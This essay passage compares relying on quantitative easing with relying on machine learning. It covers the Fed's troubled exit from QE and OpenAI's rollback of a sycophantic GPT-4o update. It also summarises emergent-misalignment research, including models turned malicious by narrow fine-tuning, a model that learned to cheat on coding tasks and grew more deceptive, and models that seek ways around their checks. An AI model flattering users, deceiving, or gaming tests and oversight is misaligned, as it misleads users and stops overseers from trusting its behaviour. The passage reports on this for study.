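A bank that wants to limit the worst miss buys the full 2 units. When a slump or a bout of inflation can reinforce itself, robust control often means buying even more. Someone has to decide which bad cases to include, which is the method's weakness. If the bank also fears that *b* might be 2.5, the same reasoning leads it to buy only 1.33 units.

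Even a bank that minimises its average loss may have reason to act strongly if it isn't sure how long a slump will last. Suppose any shortfall it leaves this year is multiplied next year by either 0.5 or 1.5, with both equally likely. The average shortfall stays the same, but the average squared shortfall is 1.25 times as large. If the bank's loss is the square of the shortfall, leaving some of it in place adds more to its expected loss than if the bank knew the multiplier was 1. Williams acknowledged earlier work showing that Brainard's result depends on what the policymaker is uncertain about.

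Bernanke judged that the purchases had to be big, but a central bank can buy trillions of dollars of bonds and still be cautious in Brainard's sense. Brainard's rule sets the share of the full dose to use, and the full dose is larger when each unit has less effect. If *m* falls from 1 to 0.5 and the standard deviation also halves, *t* is still 2 and the share is still 80%. But the full dose doubles from 2 units to 4, so the rule gives 3.2 units instead of 1.6.

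The economist Joseph Gagnon, who led the 2011 event study of the Fed's first programme, concluded in *What Have We Learned About Central Bank Balance Sheets and Monetary Policy?* that central banks should act more aggressively next time than they had after 2008. He pointed out that the runaway inflation and financial distortions some people had predicted never came, while the recovery was much slower than expected. He wrote this before the pandemic, when central banks did act more aggressively and inflation followed, though economists still dispute how much of it QE caused.

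Caution also slows learning, an effect Williams left out of his model. A bank that buys *u* units can estimate *b* by dividing the change in output by *u*, and the error in that estimate is the noise divided by *u*. Halving purchases therefore doubles the error. A central bank that always buys cautiously because it doesn't know the effect of its purchases may never learn what that effect is.

On the other side are costs that the model omits, such as financial instability. Williams showed that if these costs rise with the square of the purchases, they have the same effect as uncertainty. The rule becomes

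*u* = *m* × *y* / (*m*² + *v* + *c*)

where *c* measures the extra cost. With *c* at 0.25, the dose in the example falls from 1.6 to 1.33. Williams noted in 2013 that there was little research on such costs. One of them turned out to be the difficulty of getting out.

### The exit from quantitative easing

Vincent Reinhart, now chief economist at BNY Investments, wrote two papers about QE with Bernanke before the Fed used it. He told the Financial Times that leaving out a section on the exit and its risks was a mistake, and that QE was "a lot stickier than I thought going in". *The populist shadow hanging over central banks and QE* (Fleming, Jones and Storbeck, 2025) quotes him alongside DeAnne Julius, a former Bank of England policymaker, who once compared QE to an extramarital affair because it is easy to start and hard to end.

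The bond market's reaction in 2013, when Bernanke hinted at slower purchases, made the Fed wary of surprising investors. It did not begin to shrink its holdings until October 2017, and it did so by letting bonds mature without replacing them, rather than selling any. The reserves that banks held at the Fed shrank along with its holdings. Officials knew that reserves would run short at some point, but they didn't know at what level.

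The Fed found out in September 2019 that bank reserves had fallen too low. That month, companies paid their taxes just as investors were paying for newly issued government bonds, and both payments drained money from banks. A key overnight lending rate jumped above 5%, more than twice the Fed's target. The Fed lent cash to the market the next morning, and in October it began buying short-term government bonds to rebuild reserves.

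The Fed then bought far more during the pandemic. Its holdings rose from under $1 trillion before 2008 to a peak of about $9 trillion in the summer of 2022 (Reuters, 2026). The Fed let them run off for more than three years, until overnight rates again showed signs of strain. In December 2025 it stopped the runoff and began buying short-term government bonds. These purchases were meant to keep reserves plentiful, not to lower long-term yields as QE does. In October 2026 the holdings stood at around $6.8 trillion.

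The Fed cannot shrink its holdings much further without risking more turbulence in money markets. Banks have adapted to plentiful reserves, and regulations require them to keep large amounts of emergency cash. A much smaller portfolio would require a different way of controlling short-term rates, and probably looser rules for banks. The system that developed around the Fed's purchases is therefore much harder to reverse than any individual purchase.

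### Commitment against flexibility

The Fed also made its exit slower by promising in advance how it would proceed. Tenreyro and Wazzi examined these promises in their review of 2020 to 2024. In September 2020 the Fed said it would keep its short-term rate near zero until employment reached its maximum level and inflation reached 2% and was on track to moderately exceed it. In December it promised to buy at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it had made "substantial further progress" towards its goals. It also planned to give ample warning before slowing the purchases, and to finish buying before raising rates.

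Each promise seems reasonable, but together they could trap the Fed. Suppose it judges in January that it has made enough progress to slow its purchases. It gives two months' warning and takes another eight months to wind them down, so it finishes in November. If the conditions for higher rates are met in June, the Fed has to either break its promised order by raising rates while it is still buying, or wait five months.

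The Fed first raised rates in March 2022, and inflation peaked at just over 9% that year. Tenreyro and Wazzi argue that the Fed's promises would have made it difficult to raise rates sooner, though they take no position on whether it should have. They admit that the effect of the promises is hard to separate from that of the Fed's greater concern for employment at the time.

They prefer the Fed's wording of December 2012. That promise of low rates would lapse if either unemployment fell to 6.5% or the Fed expected inflation to exceed 2.5% within a year or two. The 2020 promise required both employment and inflation to reach their goals, and it depended on actual rather than forecast inflation. It contained an escape clause, but commentators took the clause for boilerplate.

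Tenreyro and Wazzi recommend testing such promises against unexpected scenarios before making them, much as engineers test a bridge design against an unlikely storm. In 2020, a central bank could have asked what its promises would require if inflation suddenly rose to 5%. This takes little effort, but it only helps with scenarios somebody thinks of. Clear escape clauses make a promise less effective, because it will lower long-term yields by less if investors know the bank may change its mind.

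They also want central banks to separate purchases that repair a disrupted market from purchases that stimulate the economy. The Fed's pandemic programme shifted from repair to stimulus after about six months, but its design hardly changed. The Fed kept buying mortgage bonds into 2021 although house sales were surging. The Bank of England kept the two purposes apart in autumn 2022. When pension funds' forced sales threatened the market for British government bonds, it bought bonds for about two weeks, only at prices it judged acceptable, and had sold them all by the following January.

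The rival accounts of how QE works have different implications for whether the Fed should stop buying bonds before it raises interest rates. If purchases lower yields by taking bonds off the market, the Fed can start raising rates while it is still winding down its purchases. If they work by signalling that rates will stay low, raising rates before the purchases end would make the signal less believable in the next crisis. Tenreyro and Wazzi doubt that this is reason enough to always end purchases first, because investors who wait for the purchases to end may expect sharper rate rises afterwards.

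### Losses, and the case for large holdings

In Britain, the most heated argument about unwinding quantitative easing is about money. Suppose a central bank creates £100 of reserves to buy a ten-year bond that pays £1 a year. It pays interest on those reserves at its short-term rate. If that rate rises from near zero to 4%, the bank earns £1 and pays £4 each year, a loss of £3. It could sell the bond instead, but with yields at 4% the bond is now worth only about £76, so the bank would lose about £24 at once. Selling brings the loss forward but doesn't increase it, because ten yearly losses of £3 are also worth about £24 today if the rate stays at 4%.

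The British Treasury covers the Bank of England's losses. In March 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, estimated that the whole programme would eventually cost £133.7 billion, as Fleming and colleagues report. The leaders of the Reform party complained to the Bank's governor about wasted public money. Charlie Bean, a former chief economist of the Bank, defended the early purchases but thought it was a mistake to keep buying for two years after the pandemic began, when yields were already very low.

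Bean's criticism is stronger than the complaint about total losses. Those losses have to be weighed against any benefits to jobs, output and tax revenue, which Tenreyro and Wazzi object that many evaluations ignore. Economists also measure these benefits less well than the losses. Bean's criticism does not require an estimate of them, because buying a bond at a very low yield can reduce yields only a little further and risks a large loss.

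In the United States, Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in May 2026, is leading the opposition to large holdings, which he believes distort markets. He has set up a task force on the subject, and said in October that its recommendations would probably reach the Fed's policy committee early in the first quarter of 2027. According to Reuters, he has acknowledged that there are no quick fixes.

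Donald Kohn, who was vice-chair of the Fed during the financial crisis, concedes that the pandemic purchases went on too long, but says that things would have been even worse without QE. Williams, who now runs the New York Fed, disputes the Treasury secretary's description of the Fed as using powerful new tools with mysterious effects. He told the Financial Times that the policies were "well within the long tradition of monetary theory and practice". Someone could accept both defences of QE and still oppose a permanently large portfolio, preferring that the Fed hold far fewer bonds in ordinary times.

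Supporters of a large portfolio argue that it leaves banks with enough reserves to meet sudden withdrawals and lets the Fed control short-term rates without daily intervention. Some also warn that letting banks hold less emergency cash would make the system riskier. Tenreyro and Wazzi cite British and euro-area studies in which banks with more reserves lent more. They also cite an American study in which reserves crowded out lending, because the rules limiting banks' total size counted reserves like any other asset. The benefit of a large portfolio may therefore depend on how regulators treat reserves. The 2019 episode is good evidence that too few reserves cause trouble, but it does not show that the present amount is right.

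### Withdrawing a flattering model

Software companies can often undo a change by going back to the previous version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, after an update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night engineers changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

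OpenAI could withdraw the update without knowing why it had failed. It was still investigating when it published its account on 2 May, which offered only an early assessment. The update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

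Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. Suppose a flattering answer scores 3 points less than an honest one on the main reward. Engineers separately test two additional rewards, each of which favours the flattering answer by 2 points. In each test, the honest answer still scores 1 point higher. With both rewards added, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, and training begins to favour it.

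Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests had given good results, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it, as one would expect with a model that flatters people. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

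The rollback worked because OpenAI had kept a good earlier version and the fault was obvious within days. If the fault had been subtle, the company might have built several more updates on it before anyone noticed. Rolling back also meant losing whatever was good in the update, and it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already acted on.

Withdrawing a model becomes harder once people depend on it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5. The engineers had no technical difficulty in switching GPT-4o off, but so many users protested that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days.

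### Narrow training with broad side effects

Companies often adapt a trained model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers even to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

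The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not change in this way. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and it is also harder for people to spot when they check training data by eye.

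To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the models' activity into about 2.1 million features. They ran the same questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they tested these by adding each one to the original model and subtracting the most promising ones from the misaligned models.

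The researchers named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad code makes it more likely to imitate characters who would write bad code, and those characters also have bad ideas about other things.

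Later work has tested and complicated this explanation. A feature found in a misaligned model might reflect the misalignment without causing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this possibility by extracting the persona before the narrow training begins. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the bad training also weakens some features, and that restoring certain ones makes the models behave well again.

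The damage is also far worse on some questions than on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If this result holds up, engineers could forecast some side effects before training.

### What the explanation added to the repair

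Wang and colleagues also found a simple repair. They took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, and malicious answers almost disappeared after about 120 examples. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. This repair did not use the toxic persona feature, so an engineer could have made it without knowing the feature existed.

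The repair may have been incomplete, however. The model retrained on good health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on good code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the general bad behaviour while leaving more of the original fault in place. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal by the end of retraining.

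The feature was more useful for detection. The researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and measured the feature's activity and the model's score on their misalignment test. Misalignment appeared on the test when a quarter of the health advice was bad, but with code only when three quarters of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad data, when the test still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

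An early warning like this could have helped in a case such as the GPT-4o update, where the tests looked good, but only if somebody had known which feature to watch. Wang and colleagues had an easier task because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could trigger it at will, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training. When they ranked the features by their activity on the training examples, without using the test questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. Someone would then have had to examine those features and recognise the dangerous one.

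### Techniques with a narrow base of knowledge

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the knowledge behind a technique its *epistemic base*. A technique can work with a very narrow base, when people know little more than that it works. Mokyr argues that such a technique is hard to extend to new uses and hard to debug when it fails.

Canned food fits his claim well. Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, learned to preserve food in the early 1800s by sealing it in jars and heating them. Nobody knew why this worked until Louis Pasteur linked spoilage to microbes half a century later. When manufacturers moved to much larger tins, some of the meat rotted because the heat had not reached the middle. In the 1890s two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Samuel Prescott and William Underwood, used bacteriology to work out how long and at what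 temperature to heat different tins.

QE fits this pattern only in part. In 2019 the Fed, like a canner using a new size of tin, knew roughly why banks needed reserves but learned how many they needed only when reserves fell too low. Officials then understood the cause well enough to fix the trouble within a day. The difficulty of shrinking the portfolio in 2026 has less to do with limited understanding. Both sides know broadly what would have to change, but they disagree about whether the change is worth the risk.

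OpenAI could remove the fault in GPT-4o before understanding it because going back to an old version didn't require debugging. But to release an update that kept the improvements without the flattery, OpenAI had to work out which changes had caused the flattery and add a test for it.

Emergent misalignment is the clearest exception to Mokyr's claim that a technique is hard to debug when nobody knows why it works, because training on a little good data reversed most of the damage without any theory. His claim that such a technique is also hard to extend holds up better. An engineer who knew only that training on insecure code had made one model misaligned might have checked every later data set for insecure code and still approved a collection of subtly wrong advice about car repairs. The persona explanation gives engineers a reason to check for anything a careless or malicious character might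 have written, whatever the subject.

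## How alike the two cases are

Premise 4 of the argument for reliance is that machine learning resembles QE in the respects that made QE reasonable to use: measurement, monitoring and adjustment. The two cases differ in many ways, and philosophers have worked out how to tell which differences matter.

### Judging an argument by analogy

An argument by analogy takes two things that share some features and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they had living creatures too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).

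In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in tables, using terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, about whether there might be people on the moon.

| Earth | Moon | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | Spherical | Positive (a known likeness) |
| Atmosphere | No atmosphere | Negative (a known difference) |
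| People | ? | Neutral (not yet known) |

Counting the rows would not settle the question. The moon also has mountains and is made of rock, but however many likenesses we add, people could not live there without air. Hesse therefore required that, in the familiar case, the shared features be causally connected to the feature being inferred. She also required that the other case lack nothing essential to that connection.

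Her causal requirement is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve.

Paul Bartha's version allows other kinds of connection. The arguer must explain how the shared features lead to the conclusion in the first case, and there must be no critical difference that breaks this connection in the second. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. The moon's lack of air rules out people living there, but it did not affect Galileo's argument that the moon has mountains, which he based on points of light ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight.

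For QE, it is fairly clear that measurement shows whether the tool helps, monitoring gives people a chance to notice harm in time, and adjustment lets them limit it. A difference between QE and machine learning is critical if it makes measurement, monitoring or adjustment much harder.

### Seven differences

The table shows how each difference affects the conclusion that people may reasonably rely on machine learning before anyone can fully explain it.

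| QE | Machine learning | Effect on the case for reliance | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | A method for making many tools | Weakens it | Trust |
| A few episodes | Countless repeatable runs | Strengthens it | Testing |
| An economy that nobody can open up | Networks whose every weight engineers can read | Strengthens it for those with access | Testing and correction |
| A benchmark theory that predicts no effect | Incomplete theories | Weakens it slightly | Trust |
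| A tool that does not act | Some models that can pursue goals | Weakens it for those models | Testing |
| A public body with a mandate | Mostly private firms | Weakens it | Correction |
| One policy studied for years | Models replaced within months | Weakens it | Trust |

QE is less uniform than its name suggests, since central banks have bought different assets for different reasons, but it has dozens of variants at most. Machine learning, by contrast, is a way of making tools, as carpentry is. Someone who trusts carpentry still has to check whether a particular chair will hold. The case for relying on machine learning therefore has to be made separately for each model, or at least for each narrow family of models.

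Machine learning's greatest advantage is that experiments can be rerun. An engineer can save a network, change one thing, and give both versions the same 10,000 questions, whereas no central bank can rerun 2009 without QE. If the original network gets 9,000 right and the altered version gets 9,200, the engineer doesn't have to estimate what would have happened without the change. However, test accuracy, like the fall in bond yields, is the part of the effect that is easiest to measure. Establishing whether patients live longer because their hospital bought a network is about as hard as establishing whether QE raised output.

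Engineers can also switch off a neuron and see what changes, whereas economists can't switch off the signalling channel without affecting the rest of the economy. But this requires access to the model's weights, which the leading companies keep private. Economists, for their part, can ask people what they expected, as the New York Fed did when it surveyed bond dealers. A language model can also answer questions about its own behaviour, but its answers are less reliable.

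Wallace's neutrality theorem lists conditions under which QE should have no effect, so central bankers could look for the ones that failed. Machine learning has no equally useful benchmark. Simon and colleagues describe how theorists moved from a mostly mathematical study of what is possible to a scientific effort to explain and predict what real systems do. Classical theory never implied that large networks must fail, so their success contradicts no theorem, which could count in machine learning's favour. But when a theorem's prediction fails for known reasons, users know what to check if conditions change, and that seems to matter more.

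Some models look for ways around the checks placed on them, as Gray Swan's tests for cheating showed. A bond purchase has no aims, though traders try to profit from it. Measurement and monitoring are less informative when the tool can affect what they record. This difference between models and bond purchases does not apply to a network that only labels X-rays, so it does not weaken the case for relying on one.

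The two cases differ in who can insist on a correction. American law gives the Fed the goals of maximum employment and stable prices, and its chair testifies to Congress twice a year. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and members of Parliament can question the governor in public about QE's losses. An AI company answers to its owners, its customers, the courts and any regulators with power over its products, but usually no legislature has set it a goal. A parliamentary committee can publish without a central bank's permission, whereas Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of its risk report.

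Central bank staff report larger effects from quantitative easing than outside researchers do, which suggests that accountability has not made central banks ideal judges of their own work. Customers can also leave a company, while hardly anyone can opt out of a central bank. But customers leave over faults they notice and are hurt by. If a model harms other people, such as job applicants an employer wrongly rejects, the company may lose no sales, and someone outside the market has to demand a fix.

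The last difference is how long each tool stays in use. Economists were still revising their estimates of the Fed's first programme ten years after it began, and their work was still useful because the Fed could buy the same kinds of bonds again. Suppose a careful study of a model takes 18 months and the company replaces the model every six months. When the results appear, customers are using the model's third successor. The results may still apply if the new model is similar enough, but that is another argument by analogy and needs the same scrutiny. Quick replacement does make it easier to correct known faults.

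Five of the seven differences weaken the case, but by Bartha's standard their number matters less than which ones are critical for a given tool. A hospital that uses a fixed network for one kind of scan can test it more thoroughly than any central bank could test QE, and can stop using it. Premise 4 holds there, and the network may even be safer to rely on than QE. The premise is much weaker for a general-purpose agent that changes every few months, because testers may be measuring a model that customers no longer use, or one that can exploit the test.

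### Rahimi's charge of alchemy

Machine learning researchers have used other comparisons to argue about the same gap in understanding. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and his co-author Ben Recht received a test-of-time award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field depended on tricks that worked well but that few people could explain.

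A few days later, Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, since alchemy had produced practical results. They wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention", and by rigour they mostly meant controlled experiments like a physicist's, not more mathematics. They thought "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort. They also regretted that Rahimi, through stage panic, had left out a sentence about batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. They did not understand the technique, but wrote that "it works amazingly well in practice", which is nearly what Bernanke said in his joke about QE.

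One of the talk's examples shows what such experiments can do. A change in how a computer rounded numbers ruined a network's training because of an ordinary software bug, though the failure had seemed to show that the training method was fragile. A colleague found that the computer had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1. The method divides by one minus a power of that setting, so it was dividing by zero. Two other examples were better evidence of fragility. In both, just adding numbers in a different order led training to a dramatically different solution.

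Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, rejected the charge. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists naturally study simple things and turn to complicated ones only once they have practical importance. Calling the field alchemy, he wrote, was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", two physicists who helped to found thermodynamics.

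LeCun also thought the charge was dangerous. He wrote that researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed, although there was ample evidence that it often did. They worked instead on methods that had better proofs but worse results. He compared this to looking for car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

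Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, answered that the problem was more one of teaching than of theory. An expert like LeCun had run so many experiments that he had a feel for what would work, but to a newcomer it looked like magic. Simple experiments and simple theorems would let people pass on their insights.

The two men agreed more than the exchange suggests. Both wanted more invention and more understanding, and they disagreed mainly about how much a researcher should have to explain along the way. LeCun's history is a good argument against abandoning a promising method for lack of a theory. It is a weaker argument for relying on the results, because an unexplained method that fails in a hospital can harm patients, whereas trying one in research can waste a few months of work.

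*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares alchemy with cryptography before it had a modern theory. The comparison supports Rahimi. The Vigenère cipher had a reputation as unbreakable for about three centuries, until 1863, when Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it. Its long record covered only the attacks people had thought of, and the same is true of a model's record when someone is trying to fool it.

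### How much the steam engine owed to theory

LeCun was right that the steam engine came before the theory that explained it. Thomas Newcomen built the first successful piston engine in 1712, and physicists had no sound theory of heat engines until about 1850. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The engineer John Smeaton later improved the design, mainly by careful measurement. In 1775 he replaced two engines at a Cornish mine with one that produced 72 horsepower, up from 60 for the pair, and burned roughly 60% as much coal.

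James Watt's improvement owed more to science. In 1763 Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, began repairing a model Newcomen engine that kept stopping. According to Baracca (2023), in *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency*, each stroke used about four times as much steam as the cylinder could hold, because steam condensed on metal that the cold water had just cooled. Watt also found that condensing steam could bring six times its own weight of well water to the boil, which puzzled him.

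Joseph Black, a professor at the university, could explain it. Turning water into steam takes a lot of heat without making it hotter, and the steam releases this latent heat when it condenses. In modern units, a gram of steam releases about 540 calories when it condenses, and a gram of water at 10°C needs 90 to reach boiling point, so one gram of steam can bring about six grams of that water to boiling point.

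Watt could now calculate how little cold water he needed, but using less made the engine weak. He knew from experiments by William Cullen, Black's teacher, that water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum. The warm water left in the cylinder was therefore turning back into steam and pushing against the piston. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot while the condenser stayed cold. With his later improvements, his engines used about 75% less fuel than Newcomen's for the same power.

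*James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) disputes the old saying that the steam engine did more for science than science did for it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites Watt in arguing that practice must come before theory in complex systems such as language models, and may stay ahead permanently. The history fits this argument poorly. Watt did not wait for a complete theory, but he used two recent findings about heat, and the complete theory came later.

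A wrong theory could be worse than none. The engineer Arthur Woolf passed steam through two cylinders in turn to get more work from it. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to 20 times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere. If he meant 20 pounds above atmospheric pressure (about 15 pounds), by Boyle's law it would expand to only a little over twice its volume. He therefore made the first cylinder far too small, and when the engine failed, he looked for a leak that did not exist, as *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) recounts.

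Others used theory to deny results that engines were already achieving. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated, from the theory that heat is a fluid, that an engine could never lift more than 44 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal. Cornish engineers were reporting about twice that, so Palmer concluded that their figures must be wrong. A test in London soon afterwards measured about 90 million. Economists who trusted Wallace's theorem over evidence from the bond market would have made a similar mistake.

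Correct theory eventually showed engineers where to look for improvements. The French engineer Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that an engine gets its work from the fall of heat from a hot body to a cold one. In its later form, the theory sets a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

greatest possible efficiency = 1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero, −273°C. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit on efficiency is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. Steam at 185°C, which requires much higher pressure, raises the limit to 32%. Engineers mostly ignored Carnot, but in the 1850s the Glasgow professor Macquorn Rankine taught the new science to shipbuilders. One of them, John Elder, returned to the two-cylinder engine and built a ship that burned 25% less coal than an equivalent ship with single cylinders. By about 1890 the best engines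 used a fifth as much coal as Watt's. Baracca thinks that science and technology reversed roles in this period, with science now guiding invention.

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes how high-pressure steam boilers kept exploding in the first half of the nineteenth century, and how attempts to add safety devices failed. Engineers were learning quickly about what steam did in the cylinder but knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. Accident rates fell rapidly only after the middle of the century, when engineers understood boilers better. Leveson concludes that when technology gets ahead of science, accidents have always increased until science catches up. "Always" is hard to defend, but the boilers show that engineers can learn a lot about how a machine works without learning why it fails.

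Someone who takes the steam engine as a guide to machine learning should therefore keep building, measure everything, and use partial theories as soon as they appear. Boiler explosions are also a reason to study the most dangerous failures first, even if that does little for performance. Someone who prefers the alchemy comparison would put more effort into simple experiments on the methods people already use. A laboratory could easily do both unless time and money are short, as they tend to be at companies racing one another.

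### Tools that a whole society uses at once

The owner of a steam engine chose to buy it and could compare it with his neighbour's. QE affects everyone who uses the currency, whether they want it or not, so economists have no unaffected group to compare them with. It also affects people differently. If QE raises share prices by 5%, a family with £200,000 of shares gains £10,000, while a family with no shares benefits only if the policy helps it find work or borrow cheaply.

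Machine learning becomes more like QE as more people use the same models. If one hospital in ten buys a diagnostic network, researchers can compare its patients with those of the other nine. They lose that comparison group if every hospital buys the network, and any flaw in it then affects patients everywhere at once.

The Lucas critique applies to QE because bond traders, unlike steam in a boiler, react to what they expect the central bank to do next. It also applies to machine learning wherever people change their behaviour to suit a model, as job applicants do when they rewrite their CVs for a program that screens them.

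QE also illustrates better than the steam engine how hard it can be to stop using a tool. A mine owner could scrap a bad engine and buy another, although by 1850 Britain as a whole could hardly have gone back to water wheels. The Fed has found it far harder to exit QE, because banks had come to depend on plentiful reserves. A hospital can switch off a faulty neural network in a minute, but it can keep reading scans the next day only if it still employs enough doctors who can read them themselves.
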